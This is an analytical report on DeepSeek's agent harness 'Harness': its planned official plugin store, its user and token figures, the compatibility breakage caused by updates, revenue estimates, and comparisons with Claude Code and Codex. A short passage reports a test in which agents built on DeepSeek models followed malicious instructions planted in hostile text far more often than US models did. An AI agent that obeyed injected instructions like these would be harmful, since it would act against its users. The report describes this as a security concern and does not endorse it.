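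#### Support for authors

DeepSeek also said it was preparing a support programme for plugin authors, with token incentives, technical exchanges and recommendations of their work. It wants the programme to help people try new ideas and improve their existing plugins. The details would depend on what the community needed.

The programme was still collecting expressions of interest. Amplifying noted that the form was open but the rules for taking part were pending. Nobody outside DeepSeek could tell how many tokens an author might receive, or whether the company would reward new plugins, popular ones or well-maintained ones.

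That choice will affect what people build. A reward for each new plugin would encourage authors to publish many small ones and then stop maintaining them. A reward for keeping a plugin working through several Harness versions would do more for users, and 凤凰网科技 described continued maintenance as one of the aims. Tokens would suit such a maintenance reward fairly well, because an author can use them to have an agent adapt the plugin to a new version. They are less useful to an author who prefers another company's models.

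#### An "operating system of the agent era"

DeepSeek invited start-ups and established companies to connect their products, services and expertise to Harness through plugins, and to explore working together. It did not publish terms for such partnerships.

The invitation fits DeepSeek's stated aim of making Harness the "operating system of the agent era" (Agent时代的操作系统). DeepSeek would supply the general abilities, and other developers would cover particular professions, industries and personal needs. Among the community plugins it showed, one gathers a video maker's ideas, scripts, cover designs and storyboards in one place, and another combines reading, highlighting, translating and taking notes on research papers.

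The comparison to an operating system sets a high standard, because a modern operating system normally keeps programs apart, so that a faulty calculator can't read a banking app's memory, and runs most old programs after an update. Harness plugins share one process, and an update can break them.

### The figures for 4 November

DeepSeek published four figures with the announcement. They are the company's own, and Amplifying points out that nobody has independently audited them.

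| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 million daily active users | People using Harness through DeepSeek's official API | People using Harness with other providers' models |
| About 92 trillion tokens a day | The same users | How much of the text was repeated input |
| About 35,000 third-party plugins | The period since the August release | A definition of "plugin" |
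| About 60 percent of active users | Those who had made or installed at least one third-party plugin | How many made one, and how many still use one |

#### Users

Harness had only 271,000 daily users on 30 September, according to *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token* (刘, 2026). The number grew 5.7-fold in five weeks, doubling about every two weeks. Both dates were Wednesdays, so the increase doesn't come from comparing a weekend with a working day.

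The desktop version came out the day before the earlier count and probably explains much of the growth. The small credit for new desktop users would also have drawn people to the official API and so raised the count. DeepSeek did not say how many of the new users were still using Harness a week or a month later.

Chang (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands*, says the number of active users more than quadrupled in less than three months. This is consistent with the other figures but makes the growth sound slower than it was. Chang is probably counting from Harness's first release.

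#### Tokens

Dividing 92 trillion tokens by 1.54 million users gives about 60 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone reads or writes. If these users had the same mix of tokens as in the September estimate for typical agent work, about 59 million would be repeated input, about 730,000 would be fresh input, and only about 250,000 would be written by the model.

In the same estimate, 智东西 put the cost at around 3 yuan per user per day, or less than half a US dollar, based on off-peak prices for the model V4.1 Flash. Actual costs depend on the model and the time of day.

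凤凰AI研究院 treats the total as early evidence that agents are pushing demand for computing power to a new level. Agents are surely increasing demand, but the token count exaggerates the increase because so much of the text is repeated. The 60 million figure is also an average, so a few people who run agents all day or schedule tasks overnight could account for much of it.

#### Plugins, and who made them

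DeepSeek has not explained what it counted as a plugin to reach the total of 35,000. It might have counted GitHub repositories with the "dsh-plugin" label, packages on npm, or something else. Judging by the rejected projects that 雷锋网 examined in August, a count of labelled repositories would include many that Harness cannot install. 凤凰AI研究院 reported that DeepSeek acknowledged the plugins vary in complexity. The total is reasonable evidence that many people are trying to write plugins, but it doesn't show how many plugins a user could install and rely on.

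Some reports got the 60 percent figure wrong. 凤凰AI研究院 wrote that 60 percent of users had built at least one plugin. 杨, 凤凰网科技 and TechNode reported that these users had built *or installed* one, which is a much weaker claim, since installing a plugin can take a single click.

The other figures also make the stronger claim hard to believe. Sixty percent of 1.54 million is 924,000 people. Even if each of the 35,000 plugins had a different author, those authors would be less than 4 percent of that group. DeepSeek may have left private plugins, which users can make in Creator mode, out of the 35,000, so the true share of makers could be higher, but it would have to be about 25 times higher for everyone in the group to be a maker.

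In September, DeepSeek had said that about 60 percent of users had "used" third-party plugins. If both figures refer to daily users, the number of people with plugins rose from roughly 163,000 to 924,000. The share held steady even though many less technical users had joined. But the wording changed in November to include people who installed a plugin once and never opened it, so the proportion who regularly use plugins may well have fallen.

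### Updates that break plugins

On 7 November, two days after the announcement, 快科技 reported on developers' complaints about compatibility. After a Harness upgrade, a plugin might stop working, crash Harness, or keep it from starting. Someone who relies on Harness for work then can't get anything done until they find the plugin responsible.

Cui Tianyi replied the same morning that the team was still improving plugin upgrades and compatibility between versions, and pointed to the upcoming official store. 快科技 concluded that things would not really improve until the store existed, because only DeepSeek could manage compatibility across all plugins.

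Both DeepSeek's August announcement and the project's README had warned developers to expect such changes. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026) suggested at the time that adoption might depend on stable plugins and a well-maintained API. Developers who built on a preview had fair notice, but most of the roughly 1.3 million daily users who arrived in October and early November did not choose to be testers, and many have probably never seen the README.

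Rotifer, whose plugin contains no code of its own, decided early on to avoid this trouble. While its developers were studying Harness in August, DeepSeek issued several release candidates (near-final test versions) within days and changed its numbering scheme partway through. The developers worried that DeepSeek's changes would make anything they wrote for the native plugin interface outdated.

DeepSeek was still releasing new versions quickly in November. It published 0.2.2-alpha.3 on 3 November, and by 7 November 快科技 listed the current version as the first release candidate of 0.2.2. DeepSeek offered no desktop installer for the alpha, so a plugin author might then have had desktop users on one version and command-line users on another.

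#### One plugin's record of broken versions

The developer cloudhjx has documented the problem unusually well. *DeepSeek Harness*, their plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, puts the Harness interface inside the program so that a user can select a passage in a note and ask the agent to edit it. The plugin has about 14,000 downloads. It also installs a small bridge inside Harness through an official extension point, so changes to Harness can break it.

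cloudhjx has tested the plugin with Harness versions from 0.1.5-rc.1 to 0.2.2-rc.5, and lists 0.1.2 to 0.1.4 as incompatible. DeepSeek had standardised plugin extension points in version 0.1.5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026), which may be why the tested range begins there.

Version 0.2.2 then changed how the browser interface checks that a user may connect. People who upgraded Harness before the plugin supported the new version could see an authentication request instead of the Harness panel. Harness still worked in an ordinary browser. cloudhjx added a button that reinstalls an older, tested version of Harness and restarts it.

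However, going back is slow. Installing Harness writes about 1.1 GB in some 95,000 files, and cloudhjx measured 688 seconds for an update even with everything already downloaded. Old conversations can also become unreadable because DeepSeek sometimes changes the format Harness saves them in, so the plugin backs them up before an update and has a tool to repair them. If Harness won't start, the plugin runs a separate program, dsh-fix, which opens Harness in a safe mode and looks for the cause.

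All of this is a lot of work for a developer with one add-on. Someone who wrote a word counter on a Sunday afternoon is unlikely to do the same.

#### How common the failures are

Results from *upstream radar*, the independent plugin checker, are more reassuring. Of the 100 plugins in its set, it recorded 87 as compatible, nine as needing review and four as untested. It had not reproduced any definite incompatibilities. Seven of the nine plugins under review worked in the browser but had unresolved problems in the mode without a browser, and the other two listed old versions of Harness packages as requirements.

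These results look much better than the 41 compatible and 219 doubtful integrations that Atlas Cloud reported in August, probably because the lists included different projects and defined problems differently. The detailed examples from *upstream radar* also used Harness 0.1.1-rc.2, which predates the changes in 0.1.5 and 0.2.2, so a plugin that loaded correctly in August could have failed in November.

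### How far a store could solve this

An official store could help most by testing plugins before each Harness release. Volunteers can normally test a version only after DeepSeek publishes it. Before publishing, DeepSeek could install the thousand most popular plugins on clean virtual machines, start the new Harness with each one, and send the plugin's author a report if something failed.

*upstream radar* already works in much this way. By 25 August, its developers had sent 13 reports to plugin authors. Five led to fixes that passed a second test, three ended with the author reviewing or documenting a limitation, and five were still open.

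Automatic testing also produces false alarms. DSH Better Sidebar failed its first test because the testing machine blocked one component from building. After an agent read the plugin's files and the error log, the testers permitted that component, and the plugin passed. A store that automatically hid every plugin that failed a test would have hidden one of the most popular plugins because of a fault in its own testing machine.

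The store could also warn users before they upgrade. If users saw that two of their eight plugins had no version for the new Harness, they could wait a week or switch those two off first. This would require only a reliable record of which versions work together, with no extra work for plugin authors.

Testing would still miss some failures. Two plugins can each work alone but fail together, and 35,000 plugins make more than 600 million possible pairs, so DeepSeek could test common combinations but not every pair. A test that starts Harness and loads a page also doesn't show that a plugin gives correct results.

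Abandoned plugins are even harder to deal with, because the store's tests can reveal a fault but someone still has to fix it. Plugins from outside the store, including those users made for themselves in Creator mode, might not be tested at all. People get cloudhjx's add-on through Obsidian's own directory, so a Harness store might never list it.

If a plugin stops Harness from starting, the user can't open a store page in Harness to remove the plugin. To handle this case, DeepSeek would need a safe mode that loads only its own plugins, or a repair tool that runs separately, as dsh-fix does.

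快科技 is therefore only partly right that the official store is the solution. DeepSeek is best placed to coordinate testing, but most of these failures start with changes to Harness, and DeepSeek could make fewer such changes without opening a store. A more stable API would help users of every plugin, wherever they got it.

It would also slow DeepSeek down, because once plugin authors depend on a function, the company has to keep it working or give them time to stop using it. The API is still growing. In 0.2.2-alpha.3, DeepSeek let plugins add an icon for their settings page and change the headers sent with requests to an API, and opened the right-click menus to developers. The same version gives fuller error information when a plugin fails to install, which should make some faults quicker to find.

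### What DeepSeek had not settled

The reports of the announcement leave several decisions open:

- DeepSeek gave no opening date. 快科技 took Cui's reply to mean that a new version of Harness was close, but that version need not include the store.
- It did not say who would review plugins, or whether they would do it before publication. The total of 35,000 works out at about 420 new plugins a day since August, a heavy load for human reviewers even before they look at any updates.
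- It did not say whether authors could charge for plugins, or whether it would take a share or a listing fee. The support programme offers tokens, and none of the reports mention cash.
- It did not explain how the store would rank plugins. DeepSeek plans to recommend some authors' work, and it also makes built-in plugins that outside ones can replace. Users would need to know whether a plugin is at the top because people like it, because DeepSeek chose it, or because DeepSeek made it.
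- It did not address liability. DeepSeek's safety policy tells users to install reviewed plugins from trusted sources, and many people will assume that an official store is one. DeepSeek could say, as dsh-market's volunteers do, that a listing is not an endorsement, but users may find this less convincing from the company that makes the program.
- It did not say what would happen to third-party indexes. 智东西 described the experimental Discover tab and the planned store side by side in October, without explaining how they would fit together. If the indexes stay, a plugin that DeepSeek removes from its own store could remain available one click away. If they go, DeepSeek would control most of what ordinary users see.

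### The position on 6 December 2026

The store had apparently not opened by 6 December, a month after the announcement, and no known news report or release note gives an opening date. DeepSeek's product page is labelled "Preview", and its link to community plugins leads to the GitHub topic that plugin authors have used since August. The page may be out of date, but DeepSeek would presumably have changed the link if the store had opened.

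Work on Harness itself continued. On 7 November, 快科技 mentioned the first release candidate of 0.2.2, and cloudhjx's tested range extends to the fifth, so plugin authors had more versions to check while they waited for the marketplace.

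## What DeepSeek stands to gain, and how its plan compares with Claude Code and Codex

DeepSeek gives Harness away and has not said it will charge anyone to use the store. Running the store will still cost money, for servers and probably for reviewers. DeepSeek explains its plans in terms of research and openness, while commentators mostly expect plugins to help the company sell access to its models.

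### DeepSeek's stated aims

Cui Tianyi gave the fullest account in October, in reply to people who thought DeepSeek was copying Anthropic. According to 东方财富网, Cui said DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and that the Harness team's job is to advance AGI from the harness side. Cui thinks only innovation advances AGI, and hopes the team will produce ideas that the big AI companies recognise and follow.

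These aims explain why DeepSeek made Harness so easy to change, but they don't explain as well why it plans a marketplace, because researchers can already get plugins from GitHub.

智东西 reported that under the September roadmap, DeepSeek would develop Harness and its models together, adapting Harness to each new model and training models to perform well in it. A large, varied collection of plugins could help with that training, although DeepSeek has not said it would use plugins this way.

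### What commentators think DeepSeek wants

Huxiu argues that Harness gives DeepSeek its own channel for selling the use of its models. If a model runs only in other companies' harnesses, those companies may be slow to support a new version, or may connect it through a general adapter that doesn't support its special features, and users then blame the model. With Harness, DeepSeek can add support for a new model on the day it releases it.

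The timing of the launch fits this explanation. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code* reports that DeepSeek released Harness together with the official version of its V4 Pro model and raised its API prices. The September credit for desktop users also encouraged people to try DeepSeek's own models.

But DeepSeek can sell tokens without Harness. V4 Pro works in Codex, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists an address that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, which helps people connect Claude Code. In September DeepSeek said Harness was the most popular coding agent among users of its official API. Some of those users would presumably have bought the tokens anyway and used them through another agent.

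Huxiu also expects DeepSeek to gain influence over the interfaces that other companies build on. If enough agent developers choose Harness, makers of sandboxes and memory systems will want to support its plugin API, and consultants will learn to install Harness. DeepSeek could later sell support, private installations or plugin certification, though Huxiu notes that DeepSeek had announced no such business.

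There is already some evidence of Harness's influence. Atlas Cloud quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who did not think Harness was perfect but felt "quite inspired to revisit some of our choices". But the most widely shared formats, MCP and Agent Skills, came from Anthropic, and in October DeepSeek wrote a compatibility layer for Anthropic's mods.

凤凰AI研究院 sees a broader change of strategy, in which DeepSeek competes with OpenAI and Anthropic on the range of applications around its models instead of on model performance. DeepSeek has a reason to want this because its V4.1 Flash trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The October version of V4.1 Flash scored 42.3 against Astra's 57.9, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). A plugin that handles a user's particular job well might matter more to that user than the gap between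 the models.

"Instead of" is too strong, though. The September version of V4.1 Flash scored only 31.2 on the same test, so DeepSeek was improving its model quickly while the plugins spread. The company also plans to train future models for Harness.

A fourth explanation is that DeepSeek wants records of people's work to train its models. Huxiu rejected this in August because users could keep their sessions on their own machines and Harness's telemetry, which reports on how the software runs, was off by default. Records from other companies' models would not automatically reach DeepSeek either. Faisal's later report of a default plugin that uploads session logs makes the idea harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trains on those logs. DeepSeek also wouldn't need an official store to collect them.

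### A rough estimate of the revenue

Suppose all 92 trillion daily tokens were for V4.1 Flash, at off-peak prices, in the mix that 智东西 gave for typical agent work. TechNode (2026) reported the prices in September: 0.02 yuan per million tokens of repeated input, 1 yuan for fresh input and 4 yuan for output. The September credit of 6 yuan then pays for this:

```
repeated input   120.00 million × 0.02 yuan = 2.40 yuan
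fresh input        1.48 million × 1.00 yuan = 1.48 yuan
output             0.52 million × 4.00 yuan = 2.08 yuan
total            122.00 million tokens      = 5.96 yuan
```

Ninety-two trillion tokens is about 754,000 times this amount, so the bill comes to roughly 4.5 million yuan a day, or 3 yuan per daily user. At DeepSeek's dollar prices, it is about $670,000. If every day were like that one, DeepSeek would take in around $250 million a year.

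The output makes up less than half a percent of the tokens but about 35 percent of the bill. Small errors in the assumed mix therefore matter a great deal, and so does the choice of model:

| Assumption | Estimated revenue per day |
|---|---|
| All V4.1 Flash, off-peak, 98.4 percent repeated input | 4.5 million yuan |
| Same, but half the tokens at peak prices | 6.7 million yuan |
| Same as the first row, but a tenth of the tokens for V4 Pro | 6.4 million yuan |
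| Same as the first row, but 95 percent repeated input | 7.5 million yuan |

Prices double during peak hours, which are weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. DeepSeek counted its users on a Wednesday, so if the token count is for the same day, some of those tokens must have cost more than the price used in the first row. V4 Pro costs about five times as much for the same mix. DeepSeek had planned to send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but Yotta Labs reports that the company changed its mind before then.

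The prices were still the same on 19 October, two days after DeepSeek updated the model. If they held into November, 4.5 million yuan is probably too low an estimate of revenue on a working day, and 5 to 10 million seems more likely. Free credits would reduce the cash DeepSeek receives, but only briefly. If 1.3 million new users each spent 6 yuan of credit, they would use about 8 million yuan, or less than two days of revenue.

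This is revenue before the cost of running the models, and plugins can't account for all of it, because about 40 percent of active users had never made or installed one. A store would add to DeepSeek's revenue only if it brought in new users, kept existing ones for longer, or led them to give the agent more work.

#### Why the mix matters when users can switch models

Harness users can switch to another company's model in the settings, so DeepSeek has to compete for each task. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.50 for output, which is less than the off-peak prices of $0.15 and $0.60 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. But repeated input costs $0.01 with Luna and only $0.003 with V4.1 Flash.

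For the 122 million tokens above, Luna would cost about $1.61. V4.1 Flash would cost about $0.89 off-peak and $1.79 at peak times, slightly more than Luna. These comparisons are approximate because the two models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. DeepSeek's price advantage in Harness depends on agents resending a lot of text, and on when people work. Peak prices apply for most of the working day in Shanghai but almost none of it in New York.

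### The three systems side by side

Since adding plugins to Codex, OpenAI has moved to a single plugin directory for both ChatGPT and Codex, with stricter entry rules than Anthropic's.

| | Harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How deep an extension can reach | Any part, including the sandbox, model connection and agent loop | Prompts, tool calls, the screen and built-in features, through mods | Skills, MCP connections and hooks; a new loop means rebuilding the program |
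| Who may run a catalogue | Anyone, through an experimental feature | Anyone | Anyone |
| Review before public listing | No process announced | Automated scan, and a person checks each new listing | Identity check, automated checks and human review |
| Rewards for authors | Tokens, technical exchanges and promotion, all still planned | No general payment scheme known | No general payment scheme known |
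| Choice of models | DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, in the settings | Claude by default, others through configuration | OpenAI's by default, others through configuration |
| Source licence | MIT | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 for the command-line program |
| Status in early December 2026 | Public preview; official store not open | Released; directory open | Released; directory open and shared with ChatGPT |

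#### Where they have converged

Harness, Claude Code and Codex all let outsiders publish a plugin catalogue without asking permission. OpenAI describes a Codex marketplace as a JSON file that lists plugins, much like Anthropic's.

Plugin packaging is also becoming more similar across products. OpenAI accepts manifests in the Agent Plugins format as well as Codex's own, according to *Upload and submit your plugin*. An Agent Plugins manifest has common fields for the name, version and licence, and a separate section labelled "com.openai" for anything specific to OpenAI. Other companies could add their own sections without affecting the rest.

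OpenAI has adapted its own developer plugin for Claude Code and for Cursor, a rival code editor. Those versions include the plugin's skills and its connection to OpenAI's public documentation, but omit a connector that works only with Codex. OpenAI evidently sees value in helping people use its API from inside a competitor's product. DeepSeek does the same by supporting Codex and Anthropic's request format.

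Mods have narrowed the gap between Claude Code and Harness as well, though outsiders still can't replace Claude Code's loop.

#### Where they differ

OpenAI limits what a publicly listed plugin can contain. Authors must verify their identity as a person or business before publishing. For a plugin with an MCP connection, they must also supply a video, five examples of what the plugin should do, three requests it should refuse or handle safely, and a test account if users need to sign in. In OpenAI's sample submission, a plugin that searches notes has to handle a request to transfer $100.

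OpenAI also bars plugins with hooks from the public directory, though developers can still distribute them for users to install by hand. This keeps some of the riskiest code out of the place where most people will look for plugins.

DeepSeek would struggle to copy that rule. Nearly every Harness plugin is code that runs inside the main process, so a ban on such code would leave the store almost empty. DeepSeek could start with plugins that contain only skills and connections to outside servers, or it could run ordinary plugins in a separate process and give full access only to those that need it. Without some such restriction, its reviewers would have a harder job than OpenAI's.

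OpenAI's approach has a weakness of its own. After publishing a plugin, OpenAI scans the plugin's MCP server every day and lets changes to the tools go live only if they pass automated checks. But the server runs on the author's computers, and the scan examines how the server describes its tools. An author could change what happens to users' data without changing the descriptions, and the scan would have little evidence of it. With a Harness plugin, reviewers can at least read the code that runs on the user's machine.

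### Could DeepSeek become a gatekeeper?

The MIT licence would let anyone make a version of Harness with a different store or none. If DeepSeek rejected useful plugins or demanded a share of authors' income, a competitor could publish such a version the same day. Huxiu thinks DeepSeek knows this, and that trying to charge fees or lock people in early would make Harness lose its appeal.

A company can open-source a product and still keep much control through its marketplace, as Microsoft has with Visual Studio Code. Microsoft publishes the editor's core source code under the MIT licence, but the terms of its extension marketplace allow only Microsoft's own products to use it. People who make modified versions of the editor generally rely on Open VSX, a separate registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. In 2025, Microsoft's C/C++ extension stopped working in some of those versions.

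DeepSeek could end up in a similar position without changing the licence. Most new users download its desktop app, and DeepSeek can decide what that app shows. It could put third-party indexes behind a warning, or drop the experimental feature that supports them. It could also reserve token rewards and compatibility tests for plugins in its own store. A competing version of Harness would have to keep up with DeepSeek's frequent releases while persuading users to switch.

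DeepSeek's power over plugin authors would depend heavily on where the plugin files are kept. If the official store only listed npm packages, another index could list the same packages, and an author whom DeepSeek removed would lose visibility but could still deliver updates. If DeepSeek hosted the only copies, removal would cut the author off from existing users until those users found a new source. Third-party indexes therefore limit DeepSeek's power only if they can carry the same plugins and users can find them easily.

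Some gatekeeping would be good for users, because a store that never removed anything would help the attackers who filled ClawHub with fake skills. DeepSeek could make its power easier to accept by publishing its reasons for each removal and letting authors appeal. OpenAI already emails its reasons for rejecting a plugin and accepts appeals by reply.

Plugin authors may also worry that DeepSeek will compete with them. Some people in China predicted that it would wait for authors to find profitable markets and then enter them itself. Huxiu found no evidence of such a plan, but pointed out that OpenAI had already moved into finance with ChatGPT for Excel and connections to financial data companies. A store would show DeepSeek which plugins were becoming popular, and the open licence would not stop it from making its own versions.

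### Token rewards and the lesson of the GPT Store

OpenAI made authors a bigger promise in 2024. On 10 January it opened the GPT Store for GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could customise without programming, and said users had already created more than three million of them. It promised to launch a revenue programme in the first quarter that would pay authors, starting with those in the US, according to how much people used their GPTs.

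In March 2024 OpenAI said it was testing payments with a small group of US authors, but it does not seem to have extended them to other authors. It also kept changing what it wanted people to build. It closed an earlier ChatGPT plugin system in April 2024, introduced apps in October 2025 and later built the current plugin directory. An author who followed every change would have reworked the same idea several times, probably without being paid.

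DeepSeek's offer is more modest and easier to keep. It can issue tokens without setting up bank payments or tax forms in dozens of countries, and they cost it less than their list price. The tokens could also seem more generous than they are, since a billion in the usual agent mix would be worth about 49 yuan ($7). DeepSeek could give every plugin's author that much each month, and for all 35,000 plugins the total would be around 1.7 million yuan, less than half of one day's estimated revenue.

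However, although tokens can cover an author's costs, they are a poor substitute for wages because extra tokens stop being useful quite quickly. The average Harness user consumes about 1.8 billion a month, worth roughly 90 yuan. An author who tests plugins all day might use ten times as many, and would save 900 yuan a month. A reward worth 5,000 yuan would be about 100 billion tokens, and hardly anyone could use up that many unless DeepSeek let them sell the tokens or pass them on to their plugin's users.

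Most plugin authors may be motivated by something other than money. In *崔添翼的“人民战争”* (2026), an essay whose title calls Cui's approach a "people's war", the blogger 唐二僧 argues that open-source developers care more about respect and leaving their name on something that lasts than about money. He or she compares Harness to Visual Studio Code, for which many individuals wrote extensions without payment from Microsoft. Nearly 800 people volunteered to test Harness before its release. In October, 智东西 described the community's plugins as labours of love.

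Enthusiasm is a better explanation for why people write plugins than for why they maintain them. Publishing a first version brings attention, while updating it for the fifth release candidate of Harness 0.2.2 is a chore that few users notice. DeepSeek could make maintenance more visible, for example by ranking recently tested plugins higher in search results.

A plugin can also bring customers to a service a company already sells, which gives the company another reason to keep it working. Blaxel and NodeOps, which offer remote sandboxes, are early examples on Harness. On its submission form, OpenAI asks authors whether their plugin sells products or handles payments. For companies with something to sell, a place in a busy store may be worth far more than free tokens. Companies will probably maintain the plugins that lead to sales, while popular free ones depend on a few volunteers.

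If DeepSeek rewards authors according to use, it will also need protection against faked numbers like those on ClawHub. Tokens would give ordinary authors a reason to cheat, and an agent could easily run a plugin thousands of times overnight.

### China and the markets abroad

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its AI services in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported regions in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by firms based in places such as China, wherever those companies operate.

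People in China found ways to use both products, but employers are becoming stricter. According to a TechNode headline of 4 November 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reportedly tightened access to Claude and Codex even for employees who paid for it themselves. Chinese companies have good reason to prefer an agent that a foreign supplier can't switch off.

That helps DeepSeek, but perhaps less than it seems, because developers can still run Claude Code's software with a Chinese model and mainly lose Claude itself. DeepSeek also has strong competitors in China. TechNode reported on 6 November that Tencent was expanding capacity for its Hy4 model tenfold because demand for its agent WorkBuddy was surging. Limited access to American products gives DeepSeek a large market to compete for, and the official store could help it stand out.

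Being a Chinese company is more of a problem for DeepSeek abroad. In 2025 Australia, Taiwan, and several US states and federal agencies banned its chatbot from government devices. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Officials objected mainly that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government might obtain it.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how easily hostile text could mislead agents. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading US models. DeepSeek has replaced that model several times since, so the result is weak evidence about V4.1 Flash, but cautious buyers may still remember it.

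The open licence lets such buyers avoid part of the problem. An American company could inspect the Harness source code, run it on its own servers and connect it to Claude or its own model. DeepSeek would gain a user of its plugin API but sell no tokens, and the user wouldn't appear in its daily count. Security worries may therefore reduce DeepSeek's model sales more than its influence over interfaces.

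An official store would bring back some of the worry, because it would be a Chinese company's channel for delivering code to people's computers. Chinese rules in force since 2021 also require makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning about them. If those rules cover plugins in the store, officials in Beijing could learn of a flaw before the plugin's author had fixed it. A foreign company could avoid the store by keeping a private index of plugins it had checked, but an individual probably wouldn't.

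DeepSeek has not published where its users are, so it is hard to tell how much either effect matters. A breakdown by country would help, especially if it showed whether October's growth came mostly from China.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that DeepSeek announced a store for a preview whose updates still break plugins, while Anthropic and OpenAI already have directories with reviewers. DeepSeek's supporters can reply that its competitors took a year or more to reach that stage. This is a fair defence of an early product, but it does less to justify sending that product to more than a million people.

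A deeper objection is that most people don't need to replace an agent's parts. They want it to fix a bug, and they will choose the product with the best model. Huxiu answers that the important users are agent developers, corporate IT departments and the firms that install software for them. Their customers might use a Harness-based product every day without hearing of Harness.

If Huxiu is right, the public store is aimed at the wrong customers. A bank that needs an approved sandbox will want a contract, a security assessment and someone to call when the sandbox fails, so it won't choose one from a public store that lists it alongside games and colour themes. DeepSeek has invited established companies, which suggests that it wants these customers too, but it hasn't described anything in the store specifically for them. It could offer certified plugins with guaranteed support periods, which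 would also be a more plausible source of income than a share of small sales.

The store could also succeed but earn DeepSeek very little. Anthropic and OpenAI are free to study Harness and copy whatever works, which would give their users less reason to leave. If Harness exists to sell DeepSeek's models, as Huxiu theorizes, that would be a poor result. It would still be a success for Cui, who wants the big AI companies to follow DeepSeek's ideas.
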